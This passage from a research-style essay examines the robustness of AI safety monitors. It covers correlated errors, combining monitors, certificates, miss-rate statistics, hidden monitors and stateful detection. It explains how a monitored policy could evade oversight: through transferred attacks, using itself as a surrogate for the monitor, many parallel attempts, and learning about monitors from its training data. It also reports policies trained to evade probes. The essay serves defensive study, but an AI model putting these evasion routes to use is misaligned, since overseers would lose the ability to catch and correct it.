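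The ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiment is only partly consistent with this. New probes still worked on policies that had learned to evade frozen ones, but the researchers had fitted the new probes to the changed activations. Two probes fitted before training might well both have failed.

Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that the internal representations of different models become more similar as the models grow. If so, attacks on activations could start to transfer more widely.

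### Monitors from the policy's own family

Using a monitor from the same family as the policy, or even a copy of the policy, creates two risks. The first is a shared error, where both models are wrong about an ordinary case, perhaps because neither recognises that a certain command deletes backups. The second is a transferred attack, where a search finds behaviour that fools one model and also fools the other.

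An attack made for one model can fool another even if the two rarely make the same mistakes on ordinary inputs. Szegedy and colleagues' digit-recognition networks each mislabelled only about 2% of unaltered test images, so any two could share at most that many errors. Yet attacks with enlarged perturbations transferred between networks trained on different data up to 50% of the time. To avoid counting shared errors as transferred attacks, Tramèr and colleagues counted only attacks on images that both models had originally labelled correctly.

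Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of questions and 71 models on another. Two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87%. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. Buying a monitor from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent, and better monitors may be more alike than worse ones.

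*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since two forecasters who always say 50% make identical errors. But this affects the human figure too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between models and humans.

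These studies measured answers and forecasts, not what monitors miss. Still, they suggest that a monitor from the same model family as the policy is least useful when the policy does harm through ignorance, because the monitor probably lacks the same knowledge. Shared errors also distort testing. In the earlier example, a judge that resembled the monitor made a 20% miss rate look like 6%.

If the policy can identify an action as harmful, a related monitor probably can too. But the policy can then serve as its own surrogate for the monitor, estimating how suspicious an action looks and getting roughly the answer the monitor would give. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is greatest when both are versions of the same trained model, while Liu and colleagues' results with ResNets suggest that a shared design adds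 little risk by itself.

### Whether several monitors are enough

The benefit of using several kinds of helper, as FAR.AI recommends, depends on how often they fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss a share m of the misbehaviour, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The covariance of the misses is P(both miss) − m², and each has variance m(1 − m), so

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

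The table applies this to two monitors that each miss 10%.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncorrelated) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor nearly halves the misses, but it also adds false alarms. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless behaviour and either can raise the alarm, the combined false alarm rate is between 1% and 2%. The fair comparison is with a single monitor whose threshold the developers lower until it produces as many false alarms as the pair. If lowering the threshold cuts the single monitor's miss rate to 5%, adding the second monitor is no improvement.

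The rule for combining monitors also matters. A majority vote discards correct answers that only a minority gives, which is why the vote on Colombian law did so badly. Raising an alarm whenever any monitor flags something avoids this, but if 15 independent monitors each had a 1% false alarm rate, the combined rate would be 14%.

These calculations describe misbehaviour that nobody has optimised to evade the monitors. An attacker can search for cases that all of them miss, so a low joint miss rate may not stop the attack. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this with three detectors of altered images, rejecting an image if any of them flagged it. The attacker had full access to all three and used Carlini and Wagner's attack on single detectors, replacing the single score with the highest of the three. On CIFAR-10, fooling the unprotected classifier took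 an average change of length 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, which was still invisible.

He and colleagues also attacked each detector separately and checked whether the results fooled the others.

| Detector attacked | Fooled the network that reads the image | Fooled the network that reads inner layers | Fooled the statistical test on the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
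| Network that reads the image | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Network that reads inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Statistical test on the last hidden layer | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Almost everything that fooled either of the two detector networks also fooled the statistical test, so the test caught little that the networks missed. Attacks designed to fool the test seldom fooled the networks. A developer who tried only attacks on the test would wrongly conclude that the three detectors fail largely independently.

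Components designed to complement each other didn't do much better. One defence compared a classifier's answers on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On digits, fooling the combination required changes 23% larger than fooling the colour reduction alone, but on CIFAR-10 it required smaller changes, 0.60 instead of 0.95. Even when Papernot and colleagues combined five different learning methods by vote to classify digits, attacks on one of the five fooled the vote up to 44.14% of the time.

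The attacker in He and colleagues' experiments resembles a training process that receives every monitor's score. Developers could keep one monitor out of training, but it's unclear how independent that monitor would remain. Liu and colleagues found that attacks on four networks fooled a fifth more reliably than attacks on one. This suggests that a model trained against more monitors could learn to evade the held-out one too. Gupta and colleagues, however, saw no clear difference between attacking one image classifier and attacking up to seven. Training against more monitors might also make good behaviour easier to learn than evasion, and image attacks have no equivalent of that outcome.

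A reserve monitor that withstands transferred attacks may still fail against an attack designed for it, as the updated KataGo networks did. More encouragingly, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the kinds of attack that are hardest to resist through adversarial training are also less likely to transfer. Attacks that still fool a monitor after such training may therefore be less likely to fool a second monitor.

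The second monitor is also more likely to help if it was trained on different data or receives different evidence. Tramèr and colleagues note that if two models learn from separate sets of input features, an attack designed for one would not transfer to the other. For example, one monitor could read only the policy's reasoning, and the other only the system's record of which files changed. A policy trained against both would have to find behaviour that evades each for a different reason.

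## What a robustness certificate proves, and for whom

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a small digit classifier with 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points, and it still read an "eight" correctly. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made it read the image as a "two". A certificate rules out such surprises for one input at a time. It is a proof that

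f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, x the input and ε the certified radius.

The proof establishes that the answer is stable. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, it doesn't establish that the answer is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Attacks overestimate robustness and certificates underestimate it, so

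certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Checking a standard network's robustness exactly is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. Practical certifiers therefore fail to certify some inputs on which the model is robust, but they never certify an input wrongly.

### Pushing an interval through a layer

Bound propagation replaces each input value with an interval and computes which values each layer could produce. For example, a tiny monitor might have two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. If an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, the inputs lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. The first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ and sets any negative result to zero, and the monitor's score is s = a − 2b.

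- a lies between 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.
- b lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- s lies between 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The unaltered input scores 0.6. If the monitor raises an alarm above 0.1, the alarm will stay on, because the score in terms of the inputs is s = 3x₂ − x₁, which never falls below 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The intervals don't prove this, because they allow a score of 0. They are too wide because they combine the lowest a, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest b, which needs x₁ = 0.7. If the attacker may change each input by only 0.08, the intervals give a lower bound of 0.12 and the proof succeeds.

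This slack usually grows from layer to layer. To limit it, Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in training, so the network learned weights that keep the intervals narrow. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, they raised certified accuracy from about 22% to 32%. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, with changes of a single level, they reached about 6%.

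A related method limits how fast the scores can change. If a network's scores move by at most L for each unit of change in the input, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. When the top class leads the runner-up by a margin M, no change shorter than

M / (L√2)

can alter the answer. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35. Without a known L, the margin is worthless as evidence. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose top class led by 10.2 on one image and lost that lead within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

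Most current text monitors are transformers, and this method works poorly on them. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, so no finite L covers all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certifying by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a new one that works by vote:

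1. Make many copies of the input x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run f on all the copies.
3. Return the most common label.

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner for every change to x shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

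where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R ≈ 0.64. Raising pA to 0.99 and lowering pB to 0.01 increases R to about 1.16.

With two classes, the proof is short. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share pA of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the move. Its share falls to

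Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and lowering it to 50% requires a change of length at least about 0.64.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it covers transformers too. However, the certificate applies only to the voting classifier, not to f itself. Nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which left at most a 0.1% chance that any given certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

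Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on very noisy inputs, so f normally has to be trained on them. Another option is to clean each noisy copy with an image-generating model before passing it to f. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that, for handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25, plain smoothing certifies 50.6% and smoothing with such a cleaner certifies 89.0% without retraining the classifier. The cleaned images still differ somewhat from the originals, especially at higher noise levels, which reduces accuracy.

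### How much researchers can certify

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the strongest recent results without smoothing, from networks with L = 1 and up to two billion parameters. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

| Images | Classifier | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
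| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.25 | 61% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 1.0 | 22% | 66% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |

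At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier from 2019 still certifies more images than the 2026 network. But the 2026 network needs one pass per image instead of 100,000, and its certificates don't depend on random sampling.

Adding more noise in smoothing makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 left 77% ordinary accuracy but certified no images at a radius of 1.0. Raising σ to 1.0 certified 22% at that radius and cut ordinary accuracy to 47%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that using several noise levels gives strong results at both small and large radii, which it describes as unattainable with a single noise level.

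Gaussian noise also certifies only a ball in straight-line distance, and Cohen and colleagues proved that pA and pB alone cannot certify anything beyond it. This is a serious restriction when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel, because changing each of d values by ε produces a total change of length ε√d. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, changing each value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of images even at a radius of 1.5. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the length is about 12, four times the largest radius they reported for ImageNet.

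Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. They prove that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified radius. But √d also doubles, so dividing the radius by √d gives the same certified change per pixel. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting Gaussian smoothing certificates this way can still give state-of-the-art results for per-pixel limits.

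Other kinds of noise suit other measures of distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to each input value. It reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The calculation replaces the network with a locally linear approximation, so the result is proven for the real network only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation's error.

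Certifiers are programs and can have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one certifier that uncovered exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of digit images at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common fault is to estimate L with a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, L comes out too small and every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also note that *LipNeXt* trains in reduced precision, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

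### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so text certificates use other kinds of randomness. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens at random, classifies what is left and takes a vote over many of these fragments. The certificate covers every text within r edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

Deletion works because an edited token can't influence a fragment from which it is missing. Suppose the procedure deletes each token with probability p, and an attacker replaces r tokens. All r replacements disappear from a share pʳ of the fragments, so the winning label keeps at least

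pA − (1 − pʳ)

of the vote. With p = 0.9 and pA = 0.9, four replacements leave at least 55.6%, which is still a majority. Five leave 49%, so the certificate stops at four.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and remain recognisable, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length. They tested this on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 500-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional replacement multiplies that number by several million, so only four or five extra replacements would account for the increase.

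Deleting most of the input can remove the evidence a monitor needs. At a deletion probability of p = 0.9, a ten-token command that erases a backup survives intact in one of every ten billion samples, so the classifier has to recognise the harm from what remains of its context. The perturbation set can also contain texts with a different correct label. If removing ten tokens makes a harmful transcript harmless, a certificate that covers ten deletions requires the monitor to flag the harmless version too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic proxy for similarity of meaning.

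*CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against synonym substitutions, using a dictionary database and measures of word similarity to find the synonyms. Because synonyms have similar meanings, this avoids most changes to the text's correct label, but certificates of this type don't cover inserted or deleted words.

### Certificates for agents that act

Researchers have also certified reinforcement-learning agents, which sounds closer to certifying a monitored policy. The attacker corrupts what the agent observes, such as its reading of its own speed, but not the real state of the world. Some methods certify that the agent's next action won't change, and others certify a minimum total reward for an episode. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) certifies a minimum total reward against an attacker who can spread a fixed budget of changes over all the observations in an episode.

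Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend these guarantees to people who dislike risk. They certify

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward and β is negative. This is roughly the average reward minus a penalty for its variance. With β = −0.01, a policy that earns 50 or 150 with equal chance is worth about 88, less than a policy that always earns 90. The certificate holds with 99% confidence for a smoothed policy, one that acts on observations with added noise. To make the calculation manageable, the proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, whose effects then carry through the episode. In simulated spacecraft landing and similar tasks, training for some risk aversion generally raised the certified minimum, but too much lowered it again.

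| Certificate | What may change | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Every pixel, by up to ε | The same label |
| Gaussian smoothing | The image, by a total length below R | The same label from the voting classifier, with high confidence |
| Token deletion | Up to r tokens inserted, deleted or replaced | The same label from the voting classifier, with high confidence |
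| Reward certificate | The agent's observations, within a budget | A minimum expected reward or utility, with high confidence |

The reward certificate guarantees an agent a minimum reward even if someone feeds it false readings. When a policy evades its monitor, the danger is the policy's own behaviour, and its observations may be accurate. A guaranteed minimum reward doesn't show that this behaviour is safe, because a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in its grading could have a high guaranteed minimum.

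### The premises applied to a monitored policy

All the certificates that guarantee a label rest on a fixed classifier, a stated perturbation set and a correct starting output.

Developers can keep a monitor fixed, but they have to certify it again after every update. If the monitor is a probe, they also have to decide what counts as the classifier. A certificate for the probe alone concerns activations and stays valid when the policy's weights change. A certificate that runs from text to verdict includes the policy's layers, so it no longer holds after the policy's next round of training.

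The perturbation set is harder to define for a policy, because a policy has no original behaviour that it must stay near. Testers can still certify the monitor against a few edits to a recorded transcript of misbehaviour. For four token replacements in a 500-token transcript, the certificate covers about 10²⁸ texts, but nearly all of them are the old transcript with some garbled words, and none will contain a new way to do the harm.

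The starting output must also be correct. If a monitor passes a harmful transcript, a certificate for that transcript proves that the monitor also passes every close variant. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows how to construct such cases by finding attack images that a smoothed classifier provably keeps mislabeling under any small change.

A robustness certificate is most useful to someone who has a correctly classified input that another person may tamper with. For example, a mail provider that has already caught a spam message can prove that the spammer won't get it through by altering four tokens. The developer of a monitor can get the same kind of guarantee only for misbehaviour that the monitor already catches.

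For a linear probe, a certificate is nearly free. With the score w·h + b and an alarm threshold t, the shortest change in the activations h that can switch off the alarm has length

(w·h + b − t) / ‖w‖.

If the score exceeds the threshold by 3 and ‖w‖ = 2, no change to the activations shorter than 1.5 can switch off the alarm. Cohen and colleagues show that this bound is exact for linear classifiers, so some change just longer than 1.5 does switch it off. The guarantee could be useful when developers run a policy in lower numerical precision and can bound the rounding errors in its activations.

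Such a certificate doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch harmful behaviour. Nobody knows how far a policy's activations move when it does the same harm in another way, and the attention layers between the text and the probe have no finite Lipschitz constant from which to calculate a limit. Training against the probe can also push the activations far beyond the certified radius of 1.5. The certificate covers only the region around one set of activations, so a different harmful act may produce activations that the probe already scores as harmless.

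### What 300 trials without a miss establish

Developers can instead bound the miss rate statistically. If a monitor misses a share p of misbehaviour, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 trials without a miss, the miss rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

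Such a bound doesn't require an ε or access to the monitor's weights, and it can cover misbehaviour as varied as the testers can collect. But it limits only the average miss rate, while a certificate covers every case in its set, including the one an attacker would pick. The bound also holds only for cases drawn the same way as the trials. Suppose one misbehaviour in a thousand is of a type the monitor always misses. There is a 74% chance that 300 trials include no such case. If training then shifts the policy until half of its misbehaviour is of that type, the monitor will miss at least half of the misbehaviour, even though the bound was correct when the testers calculated it.

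Smoothing uses the same calculation. When Cohen and colleagues see the same label on all n noisy copies, they conclude that pA is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. The sampling assumptions hold because the certifier generates the noise. People testing a monitor don't have that kind of control over what a future policy will do.

Testers can also easily overestimate how independent their trials are. If 300 test transcripts are variations on ten scenarios, and the monitor tends to catch or miss all the variations on a scenario together, the testers have effectively run ten trials. If the monitor misses nothing, they can then conclude only that its miss rate is below about 26%.

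When a policy trains against its monitor, the natural trial is a whole training run, because every transcript from a run reflects what that run happened to learn. Zhou and Tao's six runs ended with very different rates of cheating. If none of six runs had led to evasion, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that do would still be 39%. Lowering that bound below 1% would take about 300 runs, all without evasion.

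## Attempts, secrecy and ownership of the weights

Someone who attacks an image classifier in a benchmark can fail any number of times without consequences. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. A policy that tries to evade its monitor may set off an alarm before it succeeds, and its developers can then stop it. Classifiers with the same failure rate can therefore offer very different protection in the two situations.

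### How many attempts an evader gets

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, ends in capture with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing, so the policy can try again. Let P be the chance of success before capture. The policy either succeeds at once or ends up back where it started, so

P = s + (1 − s − c)P, which gives P = s/(s + c).

With s = 5% and c = 50%, P is about 9%. If c falls to 1%, P rises to about 83%.

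Capture requires somebody to act on an alarm in time. If a monitor flags half of all attempts but reviewers investigate only one alarm in 50, c is 1% and the policy will probably succeed. False alarms make success more likely, because reviewers who mostly find nothing may stop looking closely. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5, 495 of the 590 alarms were false.

Running many copies at once also weakens the protection. If 20 copies each make an attempt before anyone responds to the first alarm, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even though the monitor will almost certainly flag some of the others. But the copies share weights, so one confirmed case is evidence against all of them. Developers could pause every copy as soon as one sets off an alarm, though with a false alarm rate of 1%, a thousand harmless tasks would cause about ten pauses.

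These figures assume that attempts are independent. If the policy repeats one kind of evasion that the monitor always recognises, a hundred attempts are no better than one. An evader that learns from its failures can do better than the formula predicts. The adversary trained against KataGo won about 3% of its games against two Go programs it had never played, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. A Go player on the team then adapted the adversary's strategy after a few games of trial and error and often beat one of them.

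During training, c is close to zero, because the policy loses only some reward for a flagged attempt and the run continues. A final check after training can also give evasion several chances. FAR.AI expects companies to be reluctant to abandon an expensive system because it failed one check, and to adjust the training and try again. Suppose the check misses 5% of misbehaving policies, passes all good ones, and each new round of training has a 20% chance of producing a good policy. Each round then has a 20% chance of producing a good policy that passes and a 4% chance of producing a bad one that passes, so one in six of the policies that eventually pass is bad. If each round has only a 2% chance of producing a good policy, about 71% of those that pass are bad.

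### What a hidden monitor can gain

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the 19th century that a cipher should stay secure even if everything but the key is public. Opponents tend to find out how a system works, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. Researchers who study adversarial examples follow the same principle. Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can query the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that assuming full knowledge permits the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately.

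Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't meet the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The table applies both conditions to what a developer might hide from a policy.

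| Secret | Easy to replace? | Could the policy work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | No | Yes, from published research |
| The monitor's general design | No | Often, from published research |
| The monitor's weights | Only by training another monitor, which may share the weaknesses | Partly, if it sees many verdicts |
| Which tasks a person will review, chosen at random | Yes, with every draw | No |

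Hiding the monitor can still help. Some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied stopped attackers who didn't know about them and failed only against better-informed ones. Yet Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they regret not saying so explicitly. The advice against such tests is sound for a defence against determined people. A policy may really have no information about its monitor, but the developers would need evidence of that, and the next version may have more information.

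A model can get that knowledge from papers and discussions about monitoring in its training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving this material out. One objection is that the model would then be less useful for safety research. The essay suggests that developers test the model first and teach it the research only once they are convinced it is safe.

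Filtering is also imperfect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that accurate labels are expensive and that models which learn efficiently might pick up a topic from a few mislabelled examples. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a similar approach on hazardous biology. Models trained without the relevant texts still lacked the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it, but they could use the information when it was in the prompt. A policy that can search the web could likewise look up research on monitors during a task.

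Keeping a monitor secret does not protect against repeated selection, which favours policies that the monitor misses even if they have no information about it. Secrecy also makes outside testing harder, although developers can give trusted testers full access without publishing the details.

### Defences that watch for an attack in progress

Attacks that use only a classifier's answers typically send it thousands of slightly different versions of one image. A defender might therefore notice the attack before it succeeds, even if no single image looks suspicious. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first defence of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their defence stores every image an account submits as 256 numbers, computed by a neural network that gives similar images similar numbers. If a new image is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar images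 the account has already submitted, the service closes the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

Two standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier still succeeded every time, but they set off an average of 288 and 6,377 detections per image, and the attacker would lose an account with each detection. Chen and colleagues then designed attacks that disguised each query to look unlike the others. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 detections. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account would need more than a year to make one adversarial image undetected.

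The defence depends on keeping the similarity network secret. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn only about 5.6 bits of information about the network per closed account, so extracting it would probably take thousands of accounts. They also pointed out that watching queries can't stop an attacker who submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes about 13 tries if the classifier is 92% accurate.

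The next generation of defences was designed for attackers who could open accounts cheaply. One of them, Blacklight, compares each query with all users' earlier queries and refuses close matches, and standard attacks never got past it. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues broke Blacklight and three similar defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). A refusal meant that a query was too similar to an earlier one, so their method used refusals to work out how different its queries had to be. The table shows how this changed the results of Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack.

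| Defence | Task | Success of the standard attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Average queries in successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 83% | 1,646 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 14% | 92% | 8,578 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware detection | 10% | 97% | 3,924 |

The defences did make attacks more expensive, but Feng and colleagues put the cost of the extra queries at only $1 to $18.

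Defenders can't solve the problem just by openly refusing fewer queries. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) trained attacks that got past Blacklight without relying on its refusals. Their own defence, which also adapts through interaction, withstood Feng and colleagues' attack. They conclude that such defences are necessary but not sufficient. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), an attack with added randomness evaded Blacklight, which detected the competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

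Checking for similar queries also causes false alarms, because a security camera legitimately sends many nearly identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check, which examines how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores form a pattern that ordinary frames lack. The defence detected up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier defence. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack. However, that attack was designed before the second check existed, and earlier defences also did well until somebody designed an attack against them.

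Developers of a monitor have some advantages over these image services. They can record what every copy of the policy does, without having to link anonymous accounts, and search the record again months later. A deployed policy that probed its monitor would leave evidence in that record. But a policy that evades the monitor through habits it learned in training doesn't need to probe. Ordinary work can also look like probing, for example when a programming agent runs slightly different versions of a failing command. And in reinforcement learning, developers generate many similar answers to each task, so they can't use repetition to distinguish a search for evasion from normal training.

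### What owning the policy allows

A developer can examine a policy's plans, train the policy to make its misbehaviour easier to recognise, and stop it from being redeployed, whereas a mail provider has no such control over a spammer.

The defender has the weights of a model that evades its monitor, whereas in the standard white-box attack the attacker has the defender's weights. The defender can read the model's activations, rerun a suspicious task with small changes and test the model in thousands of situations. The model has no direct control over its own weights, although FAR.AI notes that in reinforcement learning it can influence them through the training data it helps to generate.

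Developers can also train the policy to be easier to monitor, which an ordinary defender can't do to an attacker. Anwar and colleagues developed an extra training stage for this. On all three sets of harmful requests they tried, it helped two text monitors and a probe predict from partial reasoning whether a policy's final answer would be safe.

Finally, developers can shut down every copy of a policy and return to an earlier version. This depends on who holds the weights. A company that rents access to a policy usually can't inspect or retrain it, and a developer that has published the weights can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

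These powers are only useful if someone notices that something is wrong. Inspection relies largely on probes and other models, which can fail in the same ways as monitors. A developer may also hesitate to withdraw a valuable product if the alarm is ambiguous.

The policy may also be more capable than its monitor. Developers often want a monitor they can afford to run on everything the policy does, which favours smaller models. A more capable policy could do harm that its monitor doesn't understand, or predict the monitor's verdicts better than the monitor can judge the policy's actions. Human review won't always help, because training has already produced systems that fool people, such as one that only appeared to grasp an object.

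However, a model doesn't need to be more capable than its monitor to evade it. FAR.AI points out that many attack algorithms are far simpler than the networks they fool, and the Go adversary lost to amateurs. Using the most capable model available as the monitor would therefore remove one disadvantage without making the monitor robust.

### Building a system around weak classifiers

If nobody can make a classifier reliable under attack, developers might still limit the damage its failures can do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should start there. They compare an ordinary classifier with accuracy A to a hardened one that is less accurate by z. A share p of the inputs are attacks, which always fool the ordinary classifier but give the hardened one no extra trouble. If all errors cost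 the same, the two break even when

z = pA.

If an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a hardened classifier must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench loses about 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it would be worth using only if attacks made up more than 5.8% of inputs.

But Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary error. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the same RobustBench model reaches break-even when a successful attack does about 61 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A missed catastrophe could easily exceed that ratio. Training can also increase the share of attacks from a monitored policy.

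They recommend alternatives to hardening the classifier: restricting when the system relies on it, adding simple rules written by people, retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its decisions. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to fool a Chinese tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have made the face classifier's robustness much less important.

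They examined eight well-known cases and found that hardened models were most useful where attackers had already stolen data or could take apart a product on their own computers. They still recommend robustness work for governments, banks and companies whose models other companies build on. They expect a well-resourced attacker to succeed eventually.

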